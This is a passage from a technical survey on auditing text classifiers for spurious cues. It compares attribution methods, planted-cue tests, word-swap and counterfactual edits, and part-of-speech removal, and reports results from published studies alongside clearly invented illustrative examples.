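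3. Train one classifier on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the cue. The first should be right almost every time and the second about half the time.
5. Compute attribution scores for the first classifier and see how often the planted token ranks first.

The fourth step shows that the classifier uses the cue. In the experiments, classifiers trained with planted cues scored at least 99.7% on these tests, while those trained without them scored 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

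They used SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or not toxic, with BERT and a recurrent network. Besides the single token, they planted two harder cues: a token that determined the label only if a second special token was also present, and a pair of tokens whose order determined the label. The table shows the percentage of planted tokens that each method ranked first, for the single token, or in the top two, for the pairs.

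| Method | BERT, SST-2, single token | BERT, IMDB, single token | BERT, IMDB, token plus context | Recurrent network, IMDB, token plus context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99 | 99 | 87 | 50 |
| Gradient, mean | 41 | 41 | 38 | 27 |
| Gradient times input | 29 | 59 | 35 | 35 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 29 | 59 | 35 | 67 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of mask or unknown-word tokens | 71 | 99 | 62 | 71 |
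| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 98 | 99 | 77 | 66 |

The first two rows use the same gradients but combine each token's gradients into a single score differently. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) nearly always found the cue in BERT, while the mean usually missed it. But the norm is never negative, so for sentiment it can't show which label a word favours.

Integrated gradients did poorly on BERT with a baseline of zeros, which Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for text. Using 1,000 points along the path instead of 100 made no difference with that baseline, so the sum check described earlier would not have revealed the problem. No method was best in every case. The gradient's length, for example, worked on BERT but found only half of the tokens in the two-token cue on the recurrent network.

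Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise. The planted tokens were also unusually easy to learn because they were new to the model and always matched the label, whereas natural cues compete with other evidence.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, planted a cue that was close to a whole part of speech. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A recurrent network with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention. A profile based on attention would therefore have shown almost no reliance on articles.

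In a second version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. Accuracy was above 97% in all 11 training runs, but the share of attention these articles received varied widely, with a mean of 15.9% and a standard deviation of 25.7 points. An attention profile from a single run could therefore have led to very different conclusions, depending on the run.

### Planted cues in language models

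Eshuijs and colleagues tested attribution methods on GPT-2 using the actors' names they had planted in IMDB reviews. In 1,000 positive reviews, they compared the attribution scores of the "negative" actor's name with those of a random name in its place. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did.

They also introduced a method that finds attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that push the model strongly towards one label, then traces that push back to the tokens. It ranked planted names above random ones about as well as LIME did, and left a clearer gap between their scores. It runs the model once per text, while LIME runs it 3,000 times. Switching off these heads cut the accuracy lost to misleading names from 30 points to 6, which is separate evidence that the heads were using the names.

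*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares attribution methods on much larger models, versions of Llama-3.1 and Mistral with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and includes random scores as a control. Its tests measure how the output changes when tokens are kept or removed according to their scores. These tests are easier to run on a large model because they don't require retraining, but the scores can't be checked against an independent answer. In the random-label experiment, Kamp and colleagues found that two tests of this general kind gave values close to zero for every method, so the tests did not reveal which method was most biased. Sarpong and Commey value planted cues because they establish what the model relies on, which can't be established from human highlights alone.

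### Cues that nobody suspects

In a planted-cue test, the analyst knows which word to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used images to study what happens when the analyst does not know the cue. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in images of one class, such as X-rays of children's hands. They then added the cue to images that the model had put in other classes, and counted the model as reliant on the cue if it moved more than 85% of them into the class with the cue. For comparison, they used models that moved fewer than 10%.

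Attribution usually highlighted the tag in models that relied on it, but it also highlighted the tag in models that didn't. For dog breeds, Adebayo and colleagues compared the integrated gradients scores with an ideal map showing only the tag, using a similarity measure that is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Similarity was 0.79 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.77 for the one that didn't. Blur was hard to detect even when the analyst knew about it.

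Two hundred people then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use. Participants who saw attribution maps gave the model that relied on spurious cues a median of 3, whether or not they had been warned about such cues. Those who saw only its predictions gave it a median of 4. Only one group clearly rejected it, with a median of 2. That group had been warned and used a method that tests for concepts named in advance.

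*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown cues. It evaluates the methods by comparing explanations from models with and without a cue, but someone auditing a single classifier rarely has a version without the cue for comparison.

A small experiment on text also suggests that unknown cues are hard to find. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, planted neutral adjectives, common first names or pronouns in IMDB reviews. Nine graduate students looked at misclassified reviews and tried to identify the planted words. Although they knew that some words were correlated with the label, they found only 31.6% of the planted words with integrated gradients. They found 47.0% when they instead saw influential training reviews with the important words highlighted. Nine people are too few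 to compare the two methods precisely.

Attribution is therefore better suited to testing a suspected cue than to finding unknown ones. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing the scores on inputs that contain the suspected cue, for the class it is thought to favour. Word counts are one source of cues to test.

### A checklist for part-of-speech profiles

Before attributing a part-of-speech profile to the classifier, an analyst should do four things:

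1. **Use two methods of different kinds.** One could be based on gradients and the other on removing words, as LIME is. Integrated gradients and gradient times input are too similar to count as two, and with a baseline of zeros they gave identical results on BERT in the planted-cue tests.
2. **Train with several seeds.** Report the range for each part of speech as well as the average.
3. **Compute the same profile for an untrained classifier.** Keep the pretrained network and give it a random classification head.
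4. **Plant a cue of the part of speech in question.** For proper nouns, insert one invented surname in texts labelled positive and another in texts labelled negative, after assigning those labels at random. Insert a third surname equally often under both labels. A good method should rank the first two highly and the third low. The third name checks for the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found.

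An invented example shows how the first three checks work together. Each number is the ratio of attribution to frequency for proper nouns in a news classifier, where 1.0 means that their share of the attribution equals their share of the text.

| | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, average of five seeds | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Range over the seeds | 2.0–2.6 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Untrained classifier | 2.1 | 1.0 |

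Integrated gradients give the higher ratio, but it was nearly as high before training, and the increase is within the range across seeds. The LIME ratio rises from 1.0 to 1.9 during training, an increase well outside that range, so it is better evidence that the classifier learned to use names. The planted surnames test whether LIME is reliable for names in this model.

A method that misses a planted cue is unsuitable, and even one that finds it may miss a weaker natural cue. Letting the planted surnames match the label only some of the time makes them more realistic. In the GPT-2 experiments, an actor's name that appeared in 0.1% of the training reviews and matched the label in 80% of those still lowered accuracy by 4 points on reviews where it didn't match the label.

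## Changing single words and watching the prediction

Eshuijs and colleagues tested their planted names by swapping one actor's name for the other's. This kind of perturbation test also works for natural cues and needs only the classifier's output. There are several ways to change a word, and each tests something slightly different.

### Five edits to one sentence

The table shows five kinds of edit to "Spielberg's new film is dull". The blank stands for the mask token, which marks a hidden word.

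| Edit | Edited text | Correct label | If the prediction changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the name | "New film is dull" | Negative | The classifier used the name, or the clipped text confused it | The name has little effect, or "dull" outweighs it |
| Mask the name | "____'s new film is dull" | Negative | The classifier used the name, or the mask token has an effect of its own | As above, or the two effects cancel |
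| Swap in a synonym | "Spielberg's new film is tedious" | Negative | The classifier depends on the particular word "dull" | It knows both words, or decides on other grounds |
| Swap in another name | "Lindqvist's new film is dull" | Negative | The two names have different effects | They have similar effects, or "dull" outweighs both |
| Rewrite to reverse the label | "Spielberg's new film is superb" | Positive | The classifier follows the opinion, as it should | It misses the opinion, or something else outweighs it |

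The invented classifier used earlier, *s* = *a* − 3*b* − 0.6*ab*, gives the original sentence a score of −2.6, or a 7% chance of being positive. The edits have these effects:

- **Deleting the name** lowers the score to −3.0, or 5%. The prediction is still negative, even though the name contributes to the score.
- **Masking the name** has the same effect if the mask token is neutral. If the mask token happens to add 0.4, the score stays at −2.6 and the name seems to do nothing.
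- **Replacing "dull" with "tedious"** changes nothing if the classifier treats the two words alike. If it never learned "tedious", only the name counts. The score rises to 1.0, or 73%, and the prediction flips to positive.
- **Replacing "Spielberg" with an unknown name** gives −3.0. If the new name is "Seagal", with an effect of −1, the score is −4.0. The difference of 1.4 then combines the effects of both names.
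- **Replacing "dull" with "superb"**, if that word adds 3, gives 4.0, or 98%.

Among the edits that should not change the label, only the synonym swap can flip this prediction, and only if the classifier hasn't learned the synonym. The flip rate, the share of texts whose predicted label changes, therefore misses a cue whenever stronger words determine the label. It is better to record the change in *s* as well, and to include sentences whose other words don't determine the label. For example, deleting the name from "Spielberg's new film is two hours long" lowers the predicted probability of a positive label from 73% to 50%.

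Changing "superb" to "dull" is a harder test for this classifier than changing "dull" to "superb", because the name already pushes the prediction towards positive. A classifier that relied mainly on the name would still predict positive after "superb" was changed to "dull".

### Text unlike the training data

A classifier trained on complete sentences has not been trained to handle missing words. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use a thought experiment to show a problem this can cause. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then measures each word's importance by masking it. Every measurement compares the prediction for a word with the same baseline, the prediction for a lone mask token. The training data does not determine that baseline, so it depends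 on the pretrained network and the random seed.

For example, suppose the classifier is 95% confident that "superb" alone is positive and that "dull" alone is negative. If it gives a lone mask token a 70% chance of being positive, masking "superb" lowers its confidence by 25 points and masking "dull" lowers it by 65. With a different seed, the classifier might give the mask token a 30% chance, and "superb" would look like the more important word.

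A common objection to such tests is that we can't tell whether the prediction changed because information was lost or because the text looked strange. Hase and colleagues find this unconvincing for a single trained model, because replacing the word did change that model's prediction. They object instead that the importance scores from these tests partly reflect accidents of training, while people expect them to reflect what the model learned from data.

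One study compared five ways of removing words from SST-2 sentences and SNLI sentence pairs, using BERT and RoBERTa with ten seeds each. Each method removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and the study treated the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered text was to the model. Replacing tokens with the mask token and hiding them from the network's attention both worked well. For RoBERTa on SST-2, accuracy was up to 5 points lower with deletion than with hiding. For BERT on SST-2, it was up to 10 points lower when the embeddings were replaced with zeros than when the mask token was used.

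The fifth method filled the gaps with words suggested by a language model and averaged the predictions. It was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, although its texts should look the most natural. Accuracy may be misleading here. If the language model completes "The film is ____" with "great", the text becomes positive, and the classifier should change its prediction.

Hase and colleagues recommend training on texts with tokens removed. For each training text, they added a copy with the same label that kept between 5% and 50% of the tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on texts with tokens removed rose by up to 22.9 points. Removing tokens also had less effect on the retrained models. On a set of yes/no questions about passages, they used a random search to find the tokens whose removal lowered confidence most.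 The average drop was 56 points for an ordinary model and 32 for a retrained one. Much of the apparent importance of those tokens may therefore have come from the ordinary model's unfamiliarity with incomplete text.

Retraining produces a different classifier, so it is little help in auditing one already in use. To test a name without retraining, one can swap in another name, which leaves an ordinary sentence. For other words, one can check whether masking the suspect word has a larger effect than masking an irrelevant word, such as "new", in the same sentences.

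### Confident predictions on nonsense

A model can also keep its prediction after the words that justified it are removed. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from a text as long as the prediction stayed the same. They tested SNLI, questions about a passage and questions about an image. The second sentence of an SNLI pair shrank to 1.5 words on average. In one pair, "Two man is dancing on the street" became just "dancing", and the model still predicted a contradiction with 71% confidence.

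Unlike the model, people did much worse on the shortened sentences. For pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, their accuracy fell from 76% on the full sentences to 28% on the shortened ones. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the first word removed was "Broncos". The passage described two teams, so nobody could answer without that word, but the model gave the same answer with about the same confidence.

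A classifier may make a confident prediction for any fragment. So if we delete "dull" from "Spielberg's new film is dull" and the prediction is still negative, the remaining words aren't necessarily negative cues. To check, we can run the classifier on texts with no opinion, such as "film is", and see which label it predicts.

To make the models less confident on nonsense, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned them to maximise

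Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*) + λ Σ *H*(*f*(*y* | *x*′))

The first sum rewards confidence in the correct label *y* for each ordinary text *x*. In the second sum, *x*′ is a shortened text and *H* is entropy, which is highest when the model considers all labels equally likely. The constant λ sets the balance between the two sums. Accuracy hardly changed, but the improvement was modest, since the average length of the shortened SNLI sentences rose only from 1.5 to 2.2 words. The models were also older than BERT.

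This remedy conflicts with the one from Hase and colleagues. Feng and colleagues train the model to treat a fragment as having no clear label, while Hase and colleagues train it to give the fragment the label of the full text. If a positive review is cut down to "Spielberg's film", Hase and colleagues' method rewards the classifier for calling that fragment positive, which could strengthen the cue an auditor is worried about.

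### When another cue takes over

All these edits share a weakness with leave-one-out erasure. Changing one adjective in "dull and tedious" may not affect the prediction while the other remains. A word's importance can therefore change when a different word is removed. Feng and colleagues observed this when they removed words one at a time from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" At one step "advertisement" was the most important word, but it became the least important after they removed one more apparently unimportant word.

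Spurious cues can substitute for each other in the same way. A review of a Spielberg film often names the actors and Spielberg's earlier films, so removing his name may still leave the classifier several clues to the director. An analyst can reduce the problem by removing all the suspect words together as well as one at a time, by using short texts, or by adding the name to sentences that contain no other cue.

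### Reviews rewritten by people

Rewriting a text to reverse its label tests whether the classifier follows the meaning. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers $0.65 per review to rewrite IMDB reviews so that they expressed the opposite opinion. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Each review took about five minutes.

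The table shows accuracy for classifiers trained on 1,700 original reviews. The last column is calculated from the other two. If a classifier is right on 80% of the originals and 51% of the rewrites, it must be right on both versions of between 31% and 51% of the reviews.

| Classifier | Originals | Rewrites | Right on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (weighted word counts) | 80.0% | 51.0% | 31–51% |
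| Naive Bayes (weighted word counts) | 74.9% | 47.3% | 22–47% |
| Recurrent network | 79.3% | 55.7% | 35–56% |
| Recurrent network with ELMo, an early pretrained model | 81.9% | 66.7% | 49–67% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 70–82% |

The support vector machine's accuracy on the rewrites was 51%, close to what guessing would give. If the edits had changed none of its predictions, its accuracy would have been only 20%, because every label was reversed and it would have been right only where it had misclassified the original. The edits therefore changed many of its predictions, but the unchanged words often outweighed them.

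Some of those words are plausible spurious cues. Linear classifiers associated "romantic", "life" and "lives" with praise and "horror", "script" and "minutes" with criticism. The workers rarely changed such words, because they don't express the opinion. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that BERT did better because it was pretrained on a much wider range of text, where these associations may not hold. More training data also helped. With 19,000 originals, BERT reached 93.2% on originals and 88.3% on rewrites, and the support vector machine reached 87.8% and 60.9%.

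The rewrites seem to be unusual in other ways, in which case the gap between the two columns overstates how much the classifiers rely on spurious cues. BERT learned to tell rewrites from originals with 77% accuracy. A support vector machine trained on rewrites scored only 58% on originals but 91% on other rewrites, which is higher than any classifier in the table scored on originals. Workers who want to reverse an opinion quickly may choose from a fairly small set of words. Some rewrites may also retain traces of the old opinion, which would mislead a careful reader too.

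Kaushik and colleagues also looked for other cues by deleting from the training reviews every passage that the workers had edited. The remaining text was compatible with either opinion, but the support vector machine, naive Bayes and the recurrent network trained on it still classified 58% to 60% of complete test reviews correctly. Some of the remaining words must therefore predict the label. BERT scored 49%, no better than guessing, but it may have needed more than 1,700 reviews to learn such weak associations.

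### Swapping names and adding negation

Ribeiro and colleagues swapped names on a larger scale in their invariance tests. They took unlabelled tweets about airlines and replaced one person's name with another ("Sharon" with "Erin") or one place name with another ("Cuba" with "Canada"). They counted a failure when the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1. The table gives the failure rates, in per cent, for the five systems they also used in their negation tests.

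| Change to the tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's name | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Another place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Another neutral word, such as "our" for "the" | 9.4 | 16.2 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Two neighbouring letters exchanged | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| A random web address or username added | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

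In all five systems, changing a neutral word had a larger effect than changing a person's name, so much of the apparent sensitivity to names may be general instability. In Google's service, changing a person's name affected the prediction for about one tweet in seven (first row), and changing a neutral word did so slightly more often. The evidence for reliance on place names is a little stronger in the Google and Amazon services, where failure rates were higher for place names than for neutral words. The names tested were also everyday ones, which should have weaker associations with sentiment than a famous director's.

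Swapping one word in a simple template gave a much clearer result. In sentences such as "I am a black woman", BERT always predicted negative when the describing word was "black", "atheist", "gay" or "lesbian", and positive when it was "Asian" or "straight". BERT had no neutral label, but its prediction still shouldn't depend on which group the sentence mentions. The commercial services did have a neutral label and returned it every time.

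In negation tests, by contrast, adding "not" should change the prediction. "The food is not poor" is at worst neutral, but Google's service failed on 54% of such sentences, Amazon's on 29%, Microsoft's on 19%, BERT on 13% and RoBERTa on 3%. Failures were more common when the negation was further from the opinion. On sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", all three services failed at least 98% of the time, BERT 74% and RoBERTa 30%.

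BERT did much better on negation in ordinary test data than in the short test sentences. About 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences contain negation, and BERT classified 91.5% of those correctly. Many of them probably contain other evidence of the opinion, which the short sentences lack.

### Synonym swaps as a filter

Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, use word swaps to sort a long list of suspects produced by attribution. Their procedure has three steps:

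1. Score each word by the attention that BERT's final layer pays to it, averaged over all the texts in a dataset, with a penalty for rare words.
2. Score the words again with the same model on a second dataset, and keep those that are much more important on the first. "Good" should matter for both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only for films.
3. Replace each remaining word with its synonyms and measure the drop in accuracy. Keep the words with a large drop.

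The third step is for words like "delicious", which passes the second step because it belongs to restaurant reviews, although it is a genuine cue there. Replacing "delicious" with "tasty" should not lower accuracy, since the classifier should treat the two words alike. If accuracy drops, the classifier probably depends more on the word itself than on its meaning.

After each step, three annotators judged whether each of the 50 highest-ranked words determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. The table shows the percentage of words that were spurious, meaning that they did not determine the sentiment.

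| Dataset | Attention only | After comparing datasets | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The swaps helped a lot on SST-2 and Yelp, but people still considered two thirds of the words on the final SST-2 list genuine. Using integrated gradients instead of attention in the first step made little difference (34% for SST-2 and 60% for Yelp).

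Some of the words judged spurious are debatable. The SST-2 list includes "recycled", which is usually a complaint when said of a plot, and the Yelp list includes "cannot", which is a negation. The Amazon list is more convincing because it mostly contains product and brand names, such as "Cuisinart" and "Pyrex".

The swaps also have problems. One kitchen review flipped from negative to positive when "keep bread I made fresh" became "keep loaf I made fresh", and another flipped from positive to negative when "iPhone" became "ipod". "Keep loaf" is ungrammatical and an iPod is a different device, so these flips could be reactions to odd text. Names have no true synonyms. Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a review saying that Spielberg "just didn't do it for me", where the prediction changes from positive to negative when his name is replaced with another of the same type, "Lee" or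 "Scott". The swap also corrects the prediction, so a test that looked only for lost accuracy would miss it.

They ran a more objective check on biographies of surgeons and physicians, selected so that gender nearly always matched profession. The method placed nine of the 12 gendered words known in advance to be spurious, such as "she" and "mr.", in its top 50.

### Discarding edits that change the meaning

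Many flips come from edits that damage the text. Chen and Besenk (2026) measured how many in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*. Metamorphic testing, a term from software engineering, means checking how two outputs relate when nobody knows the correct output for either, as the invariance tests do. Chen and Besenk tested versions of DistilBERT, BART and Qwen2.5 with 66 million to 500 million parameters on SST-2, AG News and a set of software issue reports.

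They masked each word in turn to find the one with the most influence on the prediction, then either deleted it or had a language model remove or soften it. In one example, "superb" became "good". Each edited text *x*′ then had to pass two checks against the original *x*:

min( *P*(*x* entails *x*′), *P*(*x*′ entails *x*) ) > 0.08

log( perplexity of *x*′ / perplexity of *x* ) ≤ 0.3

A separate model estimates the entailment probabilities, which measure how likely each text is to follow from the other. Perplexity is higher when a language model assigns a text lower probability, so the second check rejects clumsy edits. The table shows DistilBERT's flip rates before and after this filter. It also shows the share of edits, across all models and datasets, that human annotators judged to be fluent and to keep the label.

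| Edit to the most influential word | SST-2, before / after | AG News, before / after | Judged valid by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 17.6% / 1.7% | 2.4% / 0.8% | 19% |
| Have a language model remove or soften it | 7.1% / 2.5% | 1.6% / 0.9% | 74% |

On SST-2, the filter removed about 90% of the flips caused by deletion. The most influential word in a short film review is often the one that states the opinion, and deleting "dull" from "The film is dull" leaves no sentiment to classify. Counting those flips as errors would greatly exaggerate the classifier's reliance on spurious cues.

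The filter makes mistakes in both directions. People agreed that the label was kept in 95% of the edits that passed the entailment check, but also in 66 of the 108 that it rejected. Its threshold is also so low that an edit can pass even if the model assigns a 90% probability to one text not following from the other. One of Chen and Besenk's examples, which scored 0.65, turns "a fresh perspective" into "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". Many readers would say that this edit changed the sentiment, in which case a flipped prediction would be correct.

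Choosing the word by its influence helped only a little. When a language model edited the most influential word, 4.6% of the edits caused a flip that passed the filter, compared with 3.9% when it edited a random word. These averages cover all three datasets and four models.

Chen and Besenk also examined 2,320 flips that had passed the filter. Nearly half of the words responsible were nouns or proper nouns, but this figure is not corrected for how common those word classes are. In one case, DistilBERT predicted a different topic for a headline about European stocks once the agency tag "(AFP)" was gone. This is only one headline, but it is direct evidence that a classifier can use an agency tag, whereas word counts and average attribution scores could only suggest it.

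### The sentiment words that BERT seemed not to use

Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT used none of the sentiment words they tested. This result is based on one model and one random seed, and it deserves a closer look.

Each feature in the study was a list of words. One IMDB feature, for example, was present if a review contained "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful". GPT-4o proposed the lists after reading unlabelled texts. The ten lists that passed the statistical filter for each dataset were strong predictors, with an average odds ratio of 4.94 on SST-2 and 5.14 on IMDB. Only five of the SST-2 lists and eight of the IMDB lists occurred in enough texts to test.

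After GPT-4o had rewritten the texts, a program confirmed that the listed words were gone, and a second language model checked the label. For each pair of texts, the researchers calculated

Δ*p* = *p*(label | rewritten text) − *p*(label | original text)

where the label is the one that the feature predicts. They counted a feature as used if the average Δ*p* was below −0.03 and statistically significant. The mean was −0.0026 on SST-2 and −0.0067 on IMDB, less than one percentage point in both cases, and no feature had a significant effect.

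Ravuru and Srivastava say they expected this. Sentiment words express a text's opinion, so they predict the label without being a shortcut, and a good test for shortcuts should not flag them. In an appendix they go further and describe these words as correlations that "models have learned to ignore".

The experiment can't support that second claim, because each rewrite kept the opinion and therefore added other evidence for the label. If "The film is superb" becomes "I would happily watch it again", a classifier that relied heavily on "superb" in the original can still predict the positive label from the new wording. The result shows that BERT could do without the words on any one list, but gives little evidence about whether it used them when they were present. IMDB reviews average 231 tokens, so they usually contain plenty of other evidence even before the rewrite.

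Two of the study's other results suggest that BERT did use these words, or at least something closely tied to them. Before the rewriting stage, the researchers screened each feature on texts where it pointed to the wrong label, such as negative reviews containing "superb". The eight IMDB features passed, meaning BERT predicted the feature's label more often on these texts than on comparable texts without the feature. This isn't proof, because a negative review containing "superb" is probably more mixed than most.

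They also applied LEACE, which removes from a network's internal representation the information that a linear classifier could use to detect a feature. Erasing the eight IMDB features cut accuracy from 92% to 72%, which is hard to explain if the model ignores them. Ravuru and Srivastava reply that LEACE is imprecise and erased sentiment in general. They may be right, but then the network represents these words and the sentiment of the review in much the same way, as one would expect if it used the words to judge sentiment.

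The results for toxic comments also cast doubt on the claim that the test does not flag genuine cues. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's probability of toxicity by 67 points, the largest effect the researchers found. The test counted these insults as an exploited shortcut, although they are at least as relevant to toxicity as "superb" is to praise. A more likely reason for the different results is that praise is easy to express in other words that BERT recognises, while a comment that is still toxic without its insults is harder for BERT to detect.

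Measuring the change in probability may also hide real effects. If removing a word lowers *s* from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%, a change smaller than the 0.03 threshold. The test would miss the invented classifier's reliance on "Spielberg" too, since deleting the word from the example sentence lowers the probability of a positive label by only 2 points. The SST-2 features were also rare. The most common appeared in about 3% of positive sentences, fewer than 80 of the 2,500 in the sample.

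Two simple edits would show more about how a classifier uses "dull". The first changes "The film is dull" to "The film is Danish", which removes the opinion instead of rephrasing it. If the classifier uses "dull", its confidence in the negative label should fall much further than when "tedious" replaces the word. The second changes "A superb film about a young clerk" to "A superb film about a dull clerk", where "dull" doesn't describe the film. Both sentences are positive. If the one with "dull" gets a much lower score, and a neutral word such as "tall" does not have the same effect, the classifier is counting "dull" against the film regardless of what the word describes.

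## Removing or replacing a whole part of speech

A long film review can contain dozens of adjectives. If a classifier relies a little on each, changing one at a time will barely affect the prediction. Measuring how much a sentiment classifier depends on adjectives, or a topic classifier on proper nouns, therefore requires editing many words at once. The result then also depends on how common the part of speech is, how much text the edit destroys and whether the words were tagged correctly.

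### Four edits to a category

The table applies four edits to the adjectives in "Spielberg's new film is dull".

| Edit | Edited text | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every adjective | "Spielberg's film is" | How much the prediction depends on adjectives when all the other words are present |
| Remove a fixed number, here one | "Spielberg's film is dull" or "Spielberg's new film is" | The average effect of losing one adjective, which is comparable across categories |
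| Keep only the adjectives | "new dull" | What the classifier can predict from adjectives alone |
| Replace each adjective with another | "Spielberg's Danish film is silent" | Whether the particular adjectives matter, with their number and the grammar unchanged |

The invented classifier from earlier sections gives the original sentence a negative score of −2.6. Removing both adjectives leaves only the effect of the name, so the score rises to 1.0 and the prediction flips to positive. Removing one adjective at random flips the prediction half the time, because removing "new" has no effect. The flip is not a mistake, since the edited sentence "Spielberg's film is" expresses no opinion, but the classifier predicts positive only because of "Spielberg". Removing genuine cues can therefore expose a spurious cue that they had outweighed.

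*CausaLM* (2020) presents a method for estimating how a concept affects a classifier. To build one of its datasets, the researchers ran a tagger over 10,000 film and product reviews and made a copy of each without its adjectives, so "It's a lovely table" became "It's a table". In the median film review, the ratio of adjectives to other words was 0.138, which makes adjectives about 12% of the text. Removing them would cut about 24 words from a 200-word review.

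Deleting that many words can affect a classifier whatever their part of speech. *Double Trouble* (2021) reports that deleting a single token lowered accuracy by only about one to four points on three tasks, including film sentiment. In *On Sensitivity of Deep Learning Based Text Classification Algorithms* (2022), BERT was also robust to losing a few tokens but not to losing many. A drop in accuracy after deleting every adjective is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the effect of deleting 24 other words.

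The measured effect also depends on how the results are averaged. *CausaLM* defines an effect by averaging the probability of each label before and after the edit, then summing the absolute differences between the two averages. Suppose that removing adjectives lowers the probability of "positive" from 90% to 70% in every positive review and raises it from 10% to 30% in every negative one. If the two kinds of review are equally common, the average is 50% both times and the effect is zero, although every probability moved by 20 points. For sentiment, it is safer to record the change in the probability of the label the classifier originally predicted.

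As with single words, other words may make up for the loss of a part of speech. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (2021) removed one part of speech at a time from the sentence pairs in MNLI. BERT lost the most accuracy without nouns, verbs or adverbs and very little without conjunctions or numerals. Yet its accuracy remained fairly high even when all the nouns or all the verbs were removed, which left many of the pairs making almost no sense to a person. BERT must have used other evidence for the label, and that evidence is a good place to look for spurious cues.

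Keeping only one part of speech tests whether it is sufficient. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) did this with the text that a language model uses to predict the words that follow. In one condition, keeping only the nouns preserved 80% of the usable information, and keeping nouns and verbs preserved 87%. Keeping only function words, such as "the" and "of", preserved considerably less. These figures are for predicting words, and a sentiment classifier would probably need a different mix of parts of speech.

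A classifier trained on whole sentences has rarely seen anything like "new dull", so researchers often train a new one on the reduced text. The result then describes the data, not the original classifier. The adjective-only accuracy reported by Pang and colleagues is one such result. They compared adjectives with an equal number of distinct frequent words, but frequent words fill much more of each review, so the classifier that used them had more text to work with. A fairer comparison would also match the number of occurrences.

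### When the tagger is wrong

Suppose a review contains 30 adjectives, and the tagger finds 24 and mislabels three other words as adjectives. An edit meant to remove every adjective then leaves six in place and deletes three words it should have kept. If "dull" is among the six, the prediction will probably stay the same and adjectives will look unimportant. The same errors affect any comparison group, because the six missed adjectives count as "other words". Random tagging errors therefore tend to make categories look more alike than they are.

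Many tagging errors are systematic, and names are especially prone to them. *Cross-Domain Evaluation of POS Taggers* (2023) tested two taggers, both trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, on a fan-written encyclopedia about the Elder Scrolls video games. On words absent from the training text, they were only 78% and 80% accurate, and telling proper nouns from other categories was one of the main difficulties. Lowercasing the text made the taggers less accurate, even though the fans had capitalised words inconsistently.

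Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth (2019), in *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized*, also found that taggers perform much worse on lower-case text. Training one tagger on both ordinary and lower-case versions of the same data worked best. This matters for SST-2, which contains lower-case phrases such as "a revelatory performance by michelle williams". A tagger that relies on capitals may miss the actor's name, and an experiment that removes proper nouns would then leave it in the text.

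It helps to tag the text with its original capitals and punctuation, check a few hundred tags by hand, separately for each category, and repeat the test on the texts with correct tags. If removing names has a much larger effect on those texts, tagging errors were hiding part of the effect.

### Ten random words from a film review

Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, studied which parts of speech matter most to a convolutional network, an older type of classifier that detects short patterns of neighbouring words. They made 100 copies of each of 990 IMDB reviews and deleted ten random words from each copy. The deletions made the network misclassify 12,873 of the 99,000 copies (13%).

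The deleted words in these successful cases included at least one noun 81.7% of the time, at least one verb 77.5%, a pronoun 68.8% and an adjective 68.4%. Samadi and Sullivan concluded that the network was most vulnerable to the loss of nouns and verbs.

That conclusion requires a figure they did not report, which is how often ten random words include a noun in the first place. If nouns make up a share *q* of the text, the probability is

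*P*(at least one noun) = 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰

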